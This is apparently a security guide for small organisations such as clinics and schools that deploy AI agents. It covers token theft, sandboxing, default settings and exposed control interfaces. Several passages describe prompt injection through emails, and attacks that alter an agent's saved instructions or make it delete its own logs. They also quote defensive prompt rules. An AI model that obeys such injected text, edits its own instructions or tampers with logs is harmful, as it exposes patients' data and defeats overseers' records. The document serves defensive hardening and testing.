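A narrow account limits the damage an agent can do, but it does not ensure that each request comes from someone authorised to make it. The joint guidance of May 2026 illustrates this with a fictional organisation whose agent approves purchases and writes to vendors. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only when it installs the agent. Other agents gradually begin to rely on its output.

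An attacker then takes over a minor tool connected to the agent. The tool has little power of its own, but it can send the agent carefully worded requests, and the agent can change contracts and approve payments. The financial system confirms that the agent may approve the payment and carries out the order. No alarm sounds, and the logs show a trusted account doing its usual work.

The agent has become a confused deputy. Checking its account more often would not have stopped the payment, because the account had permission to make it. The system must also check who made the request and what that person is allowed to do.

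A patient who emails the clinic is allowed to move only her own appointment, but the agent's account can move anyone's. If the booking function accepts any appointment number the model supplies, a hidden instruction in an email can make the agent move another patient's booking. Limiting the function to the sender's own appointments prevents this, provided that it takes the sender's address directly from the mail system and not from the model. Connecting the agent through the practice manager's login would make the problem worse, because the calendar would treat a stranger's request as the manager's.

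### The theft of Drift's tokens

The largest known theft of tokens from an AI agent's supplier happened in August 2025. The supplier was Salesloft, which owns Drift, a chat agent used mainly by sales teams. Many customers had connected Drift to their customer records in Salesforce, and Salesloft held the token that each connection relied on. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains that most customers probably saw Drift as just another approved app, but connecting it had made their Salesforce data depend on the security of Salesloft's cloud systems.

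The intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code, from March to June. The Record reports that investigators from the security firm Mandiant then traced the intruder to Drift's cloud systems, where the tokens were. The tokens worked like passwords. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thieves used them from 8 to 18 August to query customers' Salesforce systems, count the accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, and export large amounts of data. They then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce on 20 August.

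Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. That figure includes some that lost nothing, such as Okta. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* counted nearly 40 companies that had publicly said they were affected by the thefts, more than 20 of them security vendors. Most of these organisations were not small, but a clinic that rents an agent also leaves its tokens with a supplier.

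Shorter-lived access tokens alone would probably have changed little. The thieves also had refresh tokens, which can fetch new access tokens, and Okta's security chief suspects that a single script collected everything in one pass. If so, even tokens that expired after an hour would have given the thieves enough time to take many customers' data. A firm end date on each connection would have helped customers who no longer needed the connection. The security company Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July but left its token active until the end of August to make sure that nothing still depended on it. The thieves took contact details of Zscaler's customers and the text of some support cases. Trend Micro attributes a breach at SpyCloud, a former Salesloft customer, to a token that nobody had properly deactivated.

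Narrower tokens would have reduced what the thieves could take from each customer. If a company used Drift only to record sales enquiries, a token without access to support cases would have prevented the thieves from reading those cases and any passwords in them. The thieves also stole tokens for Drift's email connection, which offer a partial comparison. They used these tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues say the thieves could not have reached any other accounts in those organisations, because they had access only to accounts specifically connected to Drift.

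Okta was also a target, and a different control protected it. Okta had set Salesforce to accept Drift's token only from a fixed range of internet addresses, so the thieves' attempts from other addresses failed. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* calls this the most important control that prevented a breach. Okta sells products for controlling logins, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the failed attempts are good evidence for it.

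Okta's security chief told CyberScoop that setting these limits can take days or weeks and needs help from every supplier involved. The clinic's contractor can ask the agent's supplier whether the agent connects from fixed IP addresses, and ask the calendar's vendor whether the calendar can refuse connections from all other addresses. A stronger method cryptographically ties a token to the program that received it, so that a copy is useless elsewhere, but both companies have to support this method.

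Asking suppliers about security is a weaker protection. Zscaler's security chief said that Salesloft had passed his company's security questionnaire and probably hundreds of others. Similar thefts have followed. Okta reports that attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, another business software supplier, in late 2025, exposing those of over 200 organisations. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* reports that a break-in in May 2026 at Composio, which connects agents to other services, exposed a small number of customers' GitHub tokens at one firm that used it.

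### Limits on each tool

A supplier can also give the agent too much access inside its own systems, where the clinic cannot see it. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at IBM Research attacked two proprietary agent products in 2025, with permission. One helped programmers fix faults in their code, and the other let customers build their own agents. In both, the testers could make the agent's software run commands they chose, with more privileges than the agent's work required.

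In the first product, the testers reached stored copies of code from other projects that used the service. The second product placed no limits on outgoing connections and kept data between sessions, so one customer might have seen another's data. The developers had relied partly on cloud systems that had been safe enough for ordinary software. The second product's monitoring did not flag the intrusion because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service. Two products are too few to show how common such faults are, but both had gone through commercial development and review.

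Eykholt and colleagues recommend running an agent's tools in a sandbox, under accounts with few privileges, and letting them connect only to approved addresses. They also consider fixed roles insufficient, because text from an outsider can influence what the agent does. Permission should depend on who is asking, which data they want and what the task is, much as the clinic's booking function checks the sender. The clinic cannot test any of this itself, but it can ask its supplier whether the agent's tools could reach another customer's data.

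AgentBound is a research system that enforces such limits separately for each tool. It works with tool servers, small programs that give an agent abilities such as reading files or fetching web pages, and that often run with all the rights of the person who started them. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) borrows its solution from Android phones, where an app must declare that it wants to use the camera or the user's location.

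In AgentBound, each tool server comes with a list of the abilities it needs, such as reading files or using the network. When the server starts, the user approves specific permissions, such as access to one folder and one web address. AgentBound then runs the server in a closed container that blocks everything else. If a calendar tool may contact only the calendar company, it cannot send patients' names to another address, whatever instructions the model has received.

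Bühler and colleagues had a language model write these lists for 296 popular tool servers. They sent 96 of the lists to the servers' developers, about three-quarters of whom did not reply. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is based on 21 clear verdicts, of which 17 were favourable. In a second check, two of the researchers wrote their own lists for 48 tool servers, and the automatic lists agreed with theirs on 96.5% of individual permissions. This figure is flattering because most tools need only a few of the possible permissions, and every permission correctly left off a list counts as agreement. The whole list matched for 28 of the 48 servers. Most errors were missing permissions, which would stop a tool from working but would not expose data.

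AgentBound adds little delay. On the two computers tested, it added an average of 0.6 and 0.29 milliseconds to each operation, plus a few hundred milliseconds when a tool server started. Of 14 malicious or vulnerable tool servers from two public collections, it fully stopped eight and partly stopped one. The other five attacks either stayed within the permissions the tool already had or did not touch the computer's resources.

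In the clinic, AgentBound could stop a calendar tool from reading clinical notes on the same computer, but a tool allowed to cancel appointments could still cancel the wrong one. AgentBound also has to run where the tools run, so a clinic with a hosted agent would depend on its supplier to install it.

### What the clinic's software and licences allow

Much of this needs no special product. In an ordinary office suite, the contractor can create a user account for the agent and give it access to one calendar and nothing else, although the extra account may need a paid licence. More specialised controls cost more. Microsoft offers them through Entra, the login system behind Microsoft 365, and changed the terms in August 2026.

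Microsoft makes basic agent accounts available to every customer of Entra, its login system, but most of the security features for these accounts now also require Agent 365, its product for managing agents. Entra Diff's *Licensing Agent Id* (2026) reports that Agent 365 comes with E7, the top business plan, and is available as an add-on to Business Premium, a plan for small firms, and to A5, the top plan for schools. According to Entra Diff's *Howto Target Agent Identities* (2026), sign-in rules for agents require Agent 365 together with at least Entra P1, a paid version of Entra, or the E3 business plan.

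| Control | Use in the clinic | Microsoft licence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agent account | Shows which actions were the agent's | Any Entra plan |
| Sign-in rules (Conditional Access) | Block the agent unless it meets set conditions | Agent 365 with Entra P1 or Microsoft 365 E3 |
| Risk detection (ID Protection) | Flags unusual behaviour by the account | Agent 365 with Entra P2 |
| Owner and access reviews (ID Governance) | Help to keep permissions up to date | Agent 365 with Entra P1 |

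Microsoft charges for Agent 365 by the user, so the clinic should ask whether it must pay for all 25 staff or only for those who use the agent. With only one agent, the clinic can do without the governance features and record the agent's owner and end date in a spreadsheet, with a reminder in the contractor's diary. Sign-in rules are harder to replace. According to Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Microsoft is also adding policies that deal with inactive agents. These would be most useful to a school or council with too many agents to check by hand.

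A clinic's records system and a school's pupil database each have their own accounts and permissions, so an office licence does not limit what an agent can do in them. The contractor has to ask each product's vendor whether it allows a separate login for software, whether that login can be read-only and show appointments without notes, when its tokens expire, and which plan includes all this. If the vendor offers only a key that gives access to the whole system, the clinic should keep the agent out. The records system may still be able to publish a two-week list of free slots to a separate calendar, which is enough for an agent that only drafts replies.

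Common standards, still at an early stage, may eventually make these answers easier to compare. In February 2026, America's National Institute of Standards and Technology published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents, as IT Brew reports.

### The clinic's blast radius

An agent's blast radius is everything that somebody who misused it could read, change or destroy. To estimate it for the clinic, suppose six doctors and nurses each see 20 patients a day. That makes 120 appointments a day, or 1,200 in two working weeks. If the mailbox goes back three years and gets 80 appointment emails each working day, then at 250 working days a year it holds about 60,000 of them.

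The table compares an account that can open the whole mailbox and all records with one that can open only the next two weeks of the calendar. In the second case, the mail system passes each new email to the agent separately, and ordinary code sends a fixed confirmation, so the agent's account cannot open the mailbox or send mail.

| | Full mailbox and records | Two-week calendar only |
|---|---|---|
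| Read | 12,000 medical histories and about 60,000 emails | Up to 1,200 appointments, with names and phone numbers |
| Change | Any record or booking | Bookings in the next two weeks |
| Destroy | Records, mail and the whole appointment book | Bookings in the next two weeks |
| Send | Messages to any patient from the clinic's address | Nothing |

If a thief stole a token that gave access only to the clinic's calendar, it would expose at most 1,200 of the 12,000 patients, and none of their medical histories. At three minutes a call, telephoning 1,200 patients would take the clinic 60 hours, compared with 600 hours for all 12,000. If the token were read-only, the thief could not change or delete bookings, and if the calendar showed only free and busy slots, it would reveal no patients.

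Access to the clinic's mailbox can expose more than the emails in it. Many services send password-reset links by email, so a thief who can read the clinic's mail may be able to take over its accounts with the payroll company, the laboratory or the bank, even if nobody ever connected those accounts to the agent.

The calendar figure counts only what a thief would see in one look. The two-week window moves forward every day, so a token that still works two weeks later exposes another 1,200 appointments. Over a year, the total would pass 30,000, and most of the clinic's patients would probably appear at least once. To limit the damage from a stolen token, the clinic has to restrict how long it works as well as what it can access.

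## Changing unsafe default settings

The clinic's agent now has a narrow account, but it also has its own settings, such as whether it can run commands on a computer and how long it remembers a conversation. The supplier chooses the defaults, which are the settings in place when someone first switches the agent on. An organisation with a security team might review them before connecting any patient data. The clinic's contractor will probably get the agent working and move on to the next job, so the defaults may stay in place for years.

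Li, Li and Li (2026) argue in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* that permissive defaults are among the ordinary software weaknesses that become more serious in an agent, because an agent can act immediately on whatever access it receives. They do not test this claim, but a team in Germany has tested it on four agents.

### Four agents in their default settings

For *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) installed four open-source agents, using the recommended default settings wherever possible to match what a typical user would run. The agents were OpenClaw, which was the agent in the Australian gym case; IronClaw, a similar agent rebuilt with security as a priority; Nanobot, a deliberately small agent; and NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container.

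The researchers wrote 16 attack scenarios, such as reading another user's conversation, changing the agent's configuration and deleting its logs. Each agent had its own virtual machine, which they reset to the same clean state before every attack. A monitoring program in the operating system recorded what the agent did, so the results did not depend on the agent's own account. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

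| Agent | Successful attacks | Successes among the five attacks that a sandbox should stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 of 16 | 5 |
| NemoClaw | 11 of 16 | 1 |
| Nanobot | 7 of 15 | 0 |
| IronClaw | 7 of 12 | 1 |

The totals differ because some attacks did not apply to agents that lacked the relevant feature. Nanobot's sandbox is off by default, but the researchers switched it on because the project's documentation recommends doing so, while OpenClaw's sandbox stayed off.

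Two attacks worked on all four agents. One extracted another user's data, and the other made the agent send a message to someone who had not contacted it. Both are risks for a clinic whose agent deals with many patients, and a sandbox is not designed to stop either.

The main tests used Qwen, an open-weight model. When Pirch and colleagues repeated them with GPT-5.5, 5 of the 16 attacks on OpenClaw succeeded, and 6 succeeded against IronClaw, down from 7. They conclude that the agent's software has to provide the protection, not the model. The OpenClaw figures suggest that a better model helps quite a lot, although the researchers made little effort to adapt their attacks to GPT-5.5. The clinic still can't rely on this, since its supplier may change the model.

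OpenClaw's *Security*, by contrast, describes the defaults as conservative. On an ordinary installation, the control program accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of processing the message. These settings keep strangers out, but the attackers in the German study could already message the agent or had supplied it with a malicious add-on, so both assessments can be right. United Nations University says that OpenClaw was designed for exactly one user. An agent that answers a clinic's email has thousands of users, and anyone who knows the address can send it a message.

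The clinic therefore has to change the settings before it connects real patients. The steps below cover who can control the agent, then what it can do, then what it keeps. The contractor needs two spare email addresses and an invented patient for the checks. Most examples use OpenClaw because its settings are public. If the clinic rents a hosted agent, the contractor can make some of these changes on the administration page and has to ask the supplier about the rest.

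### Default passwords

McHire is a recruitment platform used by 90% of McDonald's franchisees. Its agent, Olivia, collects applicants' contact details, asks which shifts they can work and gives them a personality test. In June 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry spent a few hours examining McHire. They write in *Would you like an IDOR with that?* (ian.sh) that they first tried prompt injection on Olivia, but it failed because Olivia seemed limited to prepared answers.

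They then noticed a sign-in link for staff of Paradox.ai, the company that supplies McHire. They entered 123456 as both the username and the password, which gave them administrator access to a test restaurant whose only employees worked for Paradox.ai. At this point they had seen no real applicant's data.

A second fault exposed the applicants' data. The researchers applied for a job at the test restaurant and saw that the website fetched their application by its number, which was about 64 million. When they lowered the number, the site showed them a real applicant's details without checking whether their account was allowed to see them. According to ian.sh, the two faults together gave access to names, email addresses, phone numbers and chats from more than 64 million applicants. That figure seems to come from the application numbers, so it may count people who applied more than once as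 separate applicants.

Communications of the ACM reports that Paradox.ai set up the test account in 2019. The password stopped working less than two hours after the researchers reported it, and Paradox.ai confirmed the next day that it had fixed both problems. It told Krebs on Security (2025) that its other customers were not affected.

Restaurant owners could not have changed that password, because the account belonged to the supplier. The clinic should ask its own supplier whether any test accounts remain in the live system, and whether the supplier's staff need a second proof of identity to sign in. The clinic can deal with its own passwords directly. The contractor should list every login that came with the agent, the calendar and the records system, including the old shared "admin" login, then delete the unused ones and give each remaining login a new password. This is more urgent if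 outsiders can reach the sign-in page.

To check the change, the contractor opens a private browser window and tries the old password, then the one printed in the manual. Both should fail. The contractor should also end any open sessions, since some products keep people signed in after the password changes.

### The sandbox

A sandbox is a closed environment in which an agent's actions cannot reach the rest of the computer. In OpenClaw, it is usually a container with its own files and, by default, no network connection. The agent's tools run inside the container, while its main control program stays outside. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* states that the sandbox is off by default, so the tools run directly on the computer unless someone turns it on.

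The best evidence for switching it on comes from *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which used four models to test several defences against an attack that depends on altering an agent's saved instructions. Without added defences, 65% of the attacks succeeded.

The researchers first added written safety instructions, taken from advice that OpenClaw users give one another. A general warning to be careful with outside content reduced the attack success rate to 55%. Telling the agent to treat emails, documents and web pages as data and never as instructions reduced it to 53%. The most specific version, which also told the agent never to change its own settings files at an outsider's request, reduced it to 37%. Such rules are only more text to the model, so it may follow the attacker's instructions instead.

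With the sandbox on, none of the attacks succeeded. The container discarded any changes the agent made to its instructions, regardless of the model's output. Zhang and colleagues ran only five trials per model for each combination, but more trials would probably not have changed the result, because it follows from how the sandbox works.

That protection depends on two other choices. OpenClaw can apply the sandbox to every conversation or leave out the main one, and the clinic should choose every conversation. The operator also decides whether the sandbox can access the agent's real working folder, which it cannot do by default. If the operator allows read-and-write access for convenience, changes made inside the sandbox reach the real files, and the protection measured in *AgentWorm* would probably disappear.

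An operator can also set the agent to run commands in the sandbox but leave sandbox mode off. OpenClaw's security audit checks for this mistake, and the command "openclaw sandbox explain" shows which mode is in force. The contractor should then put a harmless text file on the computer's desktop and ask the agent to read it. If the agent can quote the file, it is not in a sandbox.

Sandboxes also have faults. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32046* (2026) records that OpenClaw's sandboxed browser started with its internal protection turned off by default. The contractor therefore has to keep installing updates after switching the sandbox on.

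### Commands and files

An agent that can run commands can do almost anything its account on the computer allows, including installing programs and deleting folders. By default, OpenClaw lets an agent with a single trusted operator run commands without approval. Its documentation calls this "intentional UX", meaning a deliberate choice for convenience. That may suit a programmer working alone, but the clinic's agent only finds free slots and moves bookings. It doesn't need to run commands, so the contractor should block them all.

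Builderforce hosts a copy of a stricter OpenClaw configuration that requires a login, blocks commands and file tools, and keeps different senders' conversations separate. The operator can then switch individual tools back on for agents that need them.

If an agent needs some commands, the contractor should allow them by name and then check the resulting list. *AgentWorm* includes a complaint from a user who chose "Always Allow" for a command that only displays the current username. Instead of adding that command to the list, OpenClaw added the shell, which can run any other command.

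To check the block, the contractor asks the agent to run a harmless command, such as one that shows the date, and then checks the log to confirm that the software rejected it. A refusal from the agent is not enough, because it may mean only that the model declined, and different wording could get it to run the command.

Blocking commands does not protect files, because OpenClaw changes files through a separate tool. When Zhang and colleagues restricted commands but left the sandbox off, no attack ran to completion, but attacks still altered the agent's saved instructions in 75% of trials, compared with 79% without the restriction. File access therefore needs its own limit. The clinic's agent can do its work without file access. An agent that has to consult a price list or a leaflet should have read-only access to a single folder.

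The contractor can test this by putting a file about the invented patient in a folder outside the permitted one and asking the agent to find it. The contractor can then ask the agent to add a line to its own instructions, restart the agent and check for the line. The agent should not be able to find the file or change its instructions.

### Sharing agents in a school's office suite

Sharing settings determine who can use an agent and whose access rights it uses. Only the contractor and the practice manager need to manage the clinic's agent, so it should be shared with nobody else. Controlling sharing is harder in a school because its office suite may let any teacher build an agent.

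Google (2025) launched Workspace Studio, its tool for building agents, as a core service that is on or off by default depending on an organisation's settings. UC Today's *Is Google Workspace Studio's Rollout Already Ahead of Your Governance Policy?* (2026) reports that the tool then spread to all business users, who can build agents without approval from IT. According to Google's *Allow people to create and use flows*, every user can create these agents, which Google calls flows, by default, but users marked as under 18 can't include AI steps.

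Microsoft's Copilot Studio has stricter defaults. A new agent requires users to sign in, isn't shared with anyone, and connects to other systems with the permissions of whoever is using it. The agent's builder can change all three settings. A security scan warns them before they publish, but they can publish anyway.

| | Google Workspace Studio | Microsoft Copilot Studio |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create an agent | Every user, once the service is on; under-18s without AI steps | Depends on the school's licences and settings |
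| How sharing works | Another person gets a copy, including the owner's text, email addresses and file links | The creator can share the agent with the whole organisation after a warning |
| Is sign-in required? | Yes, with a school account | Yes, but the creator can remove it after a warning |
| Whose access the agent has | Its creator's | The user's, unless the creator substitutes their own |

Suppose a deputy head at a school with Google Workspace builds a flow to summarise emails from parents. The deputy head can open every pupil's welfare file, and so can the flow, because Google gives a flow the same access to Workspace data as its creator. If the flow includes a step that searches files, an instruction hidden in an email might make it search the welfare files. An administrator can block flows from accessing Workspace data by default, but Google warns that most flows will then stop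 running.

A better choice for a small school is to use Google's administration console to switch Workspace Studio off for everyone, then on for a group of two or three trained staff. Both settings are on one page, and everyone else's flows stop immediately. The school can also prevent staff from sharing skills outside the school. Google's *Allow people to share skills externally* explains that the recipient's copy includes any text and addresses the owner typed in. Google's *Manage access to steps and starters in Workspace Studio* describes another control, still in limited preview, over a step that sends data to outside web addresses. thenote.app's *More granular admin controls for Workspace Studio steps and starters*, a copy of a Google notice, says that steps are enabled until an administrator disables them.

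The age limit works only if each account has the correct age setting. Google bases a school's default age setting on the type of organisation selected in the console. A pupil whose account is marked as over 18 can use the AI steps, and a teacher whose account is marked as under 18 can't. Changes can take 24 hours, so the school should wait a day, then sign in with a test pupil account and an ordinary teacher's account and try to build a flow from each.

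In a school that uses Microsoft 365, the worst combination is an agent that has its creator's access rights and requires no sign-in. A teacher might connect an agent to the pupil database with their own login, then remove the sign-in so that parents can use it. Anyone with the link could then ask about any pupil whose records the teacher can see. Microsoft lets administrators require sign-in for every agent that users create. Administrators can also stop creators from letting an agent use their access, but this is allowed by default, according to a Microsoft notice reproduced by itelio. Microsoft (2025) added a control over who can share an agent with the whole organisation, which also had no effect until an administrator used it. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) still listed an automatic check for agents that carry their creator's credentials as in development.

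The school should also look for old agents, because Microsoft's earlier "classic" agents required no sign-in by default. Someone should open each agent's link in a private browser window and check that a sign-in page appears. They should then use a test account with no rights to pupil data to ask the agent for a pupil's record. An agent that tells parents the term dates can reasonably work without a sign-in if it can access only information the school already publishes.

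### Memory and logs

Memory lets the clinic's agent recall that a patient prefers morning appointments. It can also cause the agent to include one patient's details in a reply to another, or to retain a malicious instruction long after someone has deleted the email that contained it. United Nations University warns that OpenClaw by default puts all conversations in one shared context, so one user's history and files become visible to others.

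The clinic should start a new conversation for every email and turn off long-term memory. Staff can record a patient's preference for morning appointments in the patient's file, where they can see and correct it. To check that nothing carries over between conversations, the contractor sends the agent an invented word from one test address, then writes from the other address to ask for the word. All four agents in the German study failed a very similar test. If the clinic's agent also fails and the supplier can't fix the fault, the clinic should keep to the version that only drafts replies.

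The contractor should deal with logging last because they need to know what the finished setup will record. The log should show each email that started the agent, each tool it used, each change it made and each action the software blocked. The agent must not be able to edit the log. Pirch and colleagues tampered with the logs of three of the four agents by asking the agents to do it. Keeping a copy where the agent's account cannot write prevents this.

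Logs also contain patients' messages. The Cloud Security Alliance says that other people who use the same computer may be able to open the folder where OpenClaw stores conversations and logs. The contractor can test this by signing in to that computer as an ordinary user and trying to open the folder. The contractor can also move the invented patient's appointment and check that the log records the change, with the time and the name of the agent's account, then ask the agent to delete that log entry and check whether it is still there.

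All these settings can change later without anybody at the clinic touching them. According to OSV, a fix in February 2026 limited which conversations an OpenClaw agent could read when its operator had not chosen a setting. OpenClaw's *Release notes* show that version 2026.9.2 reversed this for installations with several agents. If the setting is missing, agents with the relevant tools can now read other agents' conversations, including those of other users. If an operator had relied on the default, updating would give those agents the wider access. The contractor should therefore write every important setting into the configuration, even where it matches the current default, and repeat the checks after each major update. OpenClaw's "openclaw security audit" command looks for many unsafe settings at once.

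### Do users change the defaults?

In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues found 104 publicly indexed OpenClaw configuration files on GitHub, the code-sharing site. The most useful were 36 backups of settings that users had actually run. None of the 36 enabled the sandbox or restricted commands, but 29 had set a login.

The researchers conclude that these users paid attention to security but protected the wrong thing. However, some of the 29 may have had a login only because they kept a default setting, as all 36 appear to have done with an unsafe one. it-huset's *Phase 3 — Security* notes that since version 2026.2.19, OpenClaw has created a login token automatically if the user has not set one up.

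The count of zero for the sandbox might also be too low. The researchers searched for a setting called "tools.sandbox", but OpenClaw's current documentation lists it under "agents.defaults.sandbox", so they would have missed any files that already used that name.

Even if the 36 files were a random sample, finding no sandbox in any of them would be consistent with nearly 10% of users having one. The sample is not random. Most people who publish configuration files are probably programmers and hobbyists, and a careful operator would keep such a file private. The files do not show whether an agent belongs to a clinic or a student, and an organisation that rents a hosted agent has no file to publish. The survey therefore gives no rate for small organisations. It does show that people skilled enough to install and back up an agent often leave its protections off, so a school office with less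 skill is unlikely to do better.

Copying someone else's setup does little to make an agent safer. Zhang and colleagues downloaded 393 ready-made instruction files from the two largest community collections and found that 216 contained no security rules. Neither collection included a configuration file, so a user who copied a template got written advice at most, and no sandbox.

### Restrictive defaults and the friction they cause

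Pirch and colleagues argue that a system should be secure without specialist configuration, because ordinary users cannot be expected to understand what each setting does. *AgentWorm* recommends specifically that OpenClaw should come with its sandbox on, and that users who don't want it should have to switch it off. The supplier makes that choice unless a law requires otherwise. The argument is strong for the clinic, because its staff won't look for a sandbox they have never heard of, but they will learn that it exists if they have to switch it off.

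The argument against changing the defaults is that people remove protections that slow them down. *AgentWorm* cites 14 GitHub complaints about faults in OpenClaw's approval system. One user, who went back to an earlier version, estimated that approvals took 20 to 30 minutes a day. If that held for the clinic, approvals would take 100 to 150 minutes in a five-day week, and the contractor works only 240 minutes a week.

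Strict settings can also break the product. For example, a tool that needs to download software fails inside OpenClaw's sandbox until someone gives it network access. Nanobot's developers leave its sandbox off because it works only on Linux, and they want the agent to run on Windows and Mac too. A user who meets several such failures in the first hour may turn off all the restrictions and end up less protected than under a moderate default.

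But the controls differ in how much inconvenience they cause. An approval step interrupts someone every time, whereas a sandbox takes effort to set up but doesn't interrupt anyone afterwards. The clinic loses nothing by blocking all commands. The objection therefore applies mainly to general-purpose assistants, whose owners want them to do many different things, and much less to an agent with one narrow job.

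For general-purpose agents, OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* describes a compromise. Commands on an approved list run immediately. A second model reviews any other command and can allow it once if the risk is low, and a person decides the uncertain cases. This should reduce interruptions, although the reviewing model can make mistakes too. Users have to switch this system on themselves because the developers left the default unchanged.

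Microsoft's warnings are a weaker compromise, since a teacher who wants to finish an agent before the next lesson can click past them. The teacher can't click past an administrator's block, but somebody has to respond when the block interferes with real work, or staff will turn to personal accounts that the school can't see. If a restriction stops the clinic's agent from doing its job, the contractor should loosen only that setting, record why, and repeat the check for it, leaving the sandbox on.

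## Administering agents remotely and controlling outside access

The contractor changes an agent's settings through its control interface, the web page, port or app used to configure and command it. With only four paid hours a week, the contractor will want to open the interface from home, but this may also let strangers reach it. If the clinic rents its agent, the interface is the supplier's administration page, which is on the internet by design, so the login is the main protection. If the clinic runs the agent itself, it decides who can reach the interface, and it can easily get this wrong without noticing.

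### How a control interface ends up on the internet

A program that accepts connections has a port, which is a number that identifies it on its computer, and a listening address, which determines where connections can come from. OpenClaw normally uses port 18789. A program listening on 127.0.0.1, the "loopback" address, accepts connections only from its own computer, while one listening on 0.0.0.0 accepts them from every network the computer is attached to.

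In an office, listening on 0.0.0.0 usually exposes the agent to other computers in the building but not to the internet, because the router discards incoming connections that no computer inside requested. Port forwarding removes this protection for a particular computer by telling the router to pass outside connections to it. The contractor might set this up to fix a setting from home, then forget about it. A rented cloud server often has its own public address and no office router in front of it, so listening on 0.0.0.0 may be enough to expose the agent to the internet.

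Containers make the problem harder to see. A container has its own loopback address, and a program that listens only there cannot receive connections that the computer forwards into the container. According to OpenClaw's *docs(gateway): document Docker bridge networking and loopback bind caveat*, the usual remedy is to have the program listen beyond the loopback address or let the container share the computer's network. Docker, a widely used container program, forwards traffic by a route that bypasses the ordinary firewall rules. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* explains that rules for a container's ports therefore have to go in a special list. The contractor could block port 18789 in the ordinary firewall, see the rule marked as active, and still leave the port open.

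A reverse proxy, which receives web traffic and passes it to another program, can expose an agent that listens only on loopback, meaning it accepts connections only from its own computer. The proxy's connection comes from that same computer, so the agent may treat it as trusted. *CVE-2026-26316 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes such a fault in an optional OpenClaw plug-in for iMessage. Before version 2026.2.13, the plug-in could accept a message as genuine because it came from a local address, even if the password was wrong or missing.

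If the interface has no login, anyone who finds it can command the agent. A login helps, but whoever gets past it usually has full control. OpenClaw's shared token for its web interface grants administrator rights, and a program that presents it cannot request narrower ones. The contractor should therefore never give the token to someone who only wants to read the logs.

Administrators left interfaces open long before AI agents existed. *No Keys to the Kingdom Required* (Karl, Musch and colleagues, 2022) examined 25 popular applications for tasks such as managing websites, databases and groups of servers. In 18 of them, outsiders could reach powerful functions without a login. Of these, nine were open by default, four had been open by default in older versions, and the other five became open after an easy mistake.

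The researchers then scanned about 3.5 billion internet addresses in less than a day and found 4,221 installations that a stranger could have taken over. More than half were still open four weeks later. They also put the 18 applications online as bait, and attackers broke into seven of them within four weeks, some within hours. Updates alone would not have closed these openings, because the software was working as designed. One commercial security scanner detected five of the 18 problems and another detected three, so a clean scan would not have shown that an installation was safe.

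*InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) observes that many products for running AI models are designed for trusted networks and leave the operator to supply the protection. It cites a survey of 320,102 publicly reachable language-model services, which found that logins and encryption were often missing. Scanning services list such systems within hours of their going online, so a clinic cannot rely on its address staying unknown.

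### The OpenClaw scans of early 2026

Three companies scanned the internet for OpenClaw's control pages as the agent became popular. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* tracked a rise from around 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. Hunt.io's *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) analysed 17,470. SecurityScorecard found 40,214, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*.

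| Company | Date in 2026 | Count | How it recognised OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January (scan) | 21,639 | Page titles with either of the product's two earlier names |
| Hunt.io | 3 February (publication) | 17,470 | Page titles with any of its three names |
| SecurityScorecard | 9 February (publication) | 40,214 | The small icon that a website shows in a browser tab |

Much of the difference comes from the search method. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that SecurityScorecard first searched by page title and found 24,034 installations, close to the Censys figure. Searching by icon raised the total to 40,214, of which 23,505 showed an active control panel. Some of the increase came from people installing OpenClaw during the investigation.

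The number of pages found also depends on which product names are searched. The product began as Clawdbot, became Moltbot on 27 January and was OpenClaw by the end of that week. Censys did not search for "OpenClaw". Hunt.io did, but still found fewer pages, perhaps because the two companies scan different addresses and ports at different times.

The 40,214 installations SecurityScorecard found shared 28,663 internet addresses, because one server can run several copies or answer on several ports, so there were probably far fewer owners than installations. None of the scans shows what share of OpenClaw users were exposed, because nobody counted the agents that were hidden from the internet. SecurityScorecard linked some installations to healthcare, government and education, but the published figures do not show how many belonged to small organisations.

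The share of installations with security flaws is less certain than the total number of installations. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 63% of the installations SecurityScorecard observed were vulnerable, and that attackers could run their own commands on 12,812, about 32% of the total. But SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4% as the share it flagged. The percentages may differ because they reflect different dates or definitions.

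Hunt.io calls all the installations it found vulnerable to one flaw, CVE-2026-25253, but a page title does not show whether the owner has installed the fix. Hunt.io describes the flaw as a web address from which anyone could download stored keys without logging in, while Techzine describes a malicious link that steals the agent's login token when the owner clicks it. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), an outside review of OpenClaw's code, supports Techzine's version. The difference matters to the clinic because the malicious link works even on an agent that listens only on loopback, so updating would have stopped the attack but hiding the control page would not.

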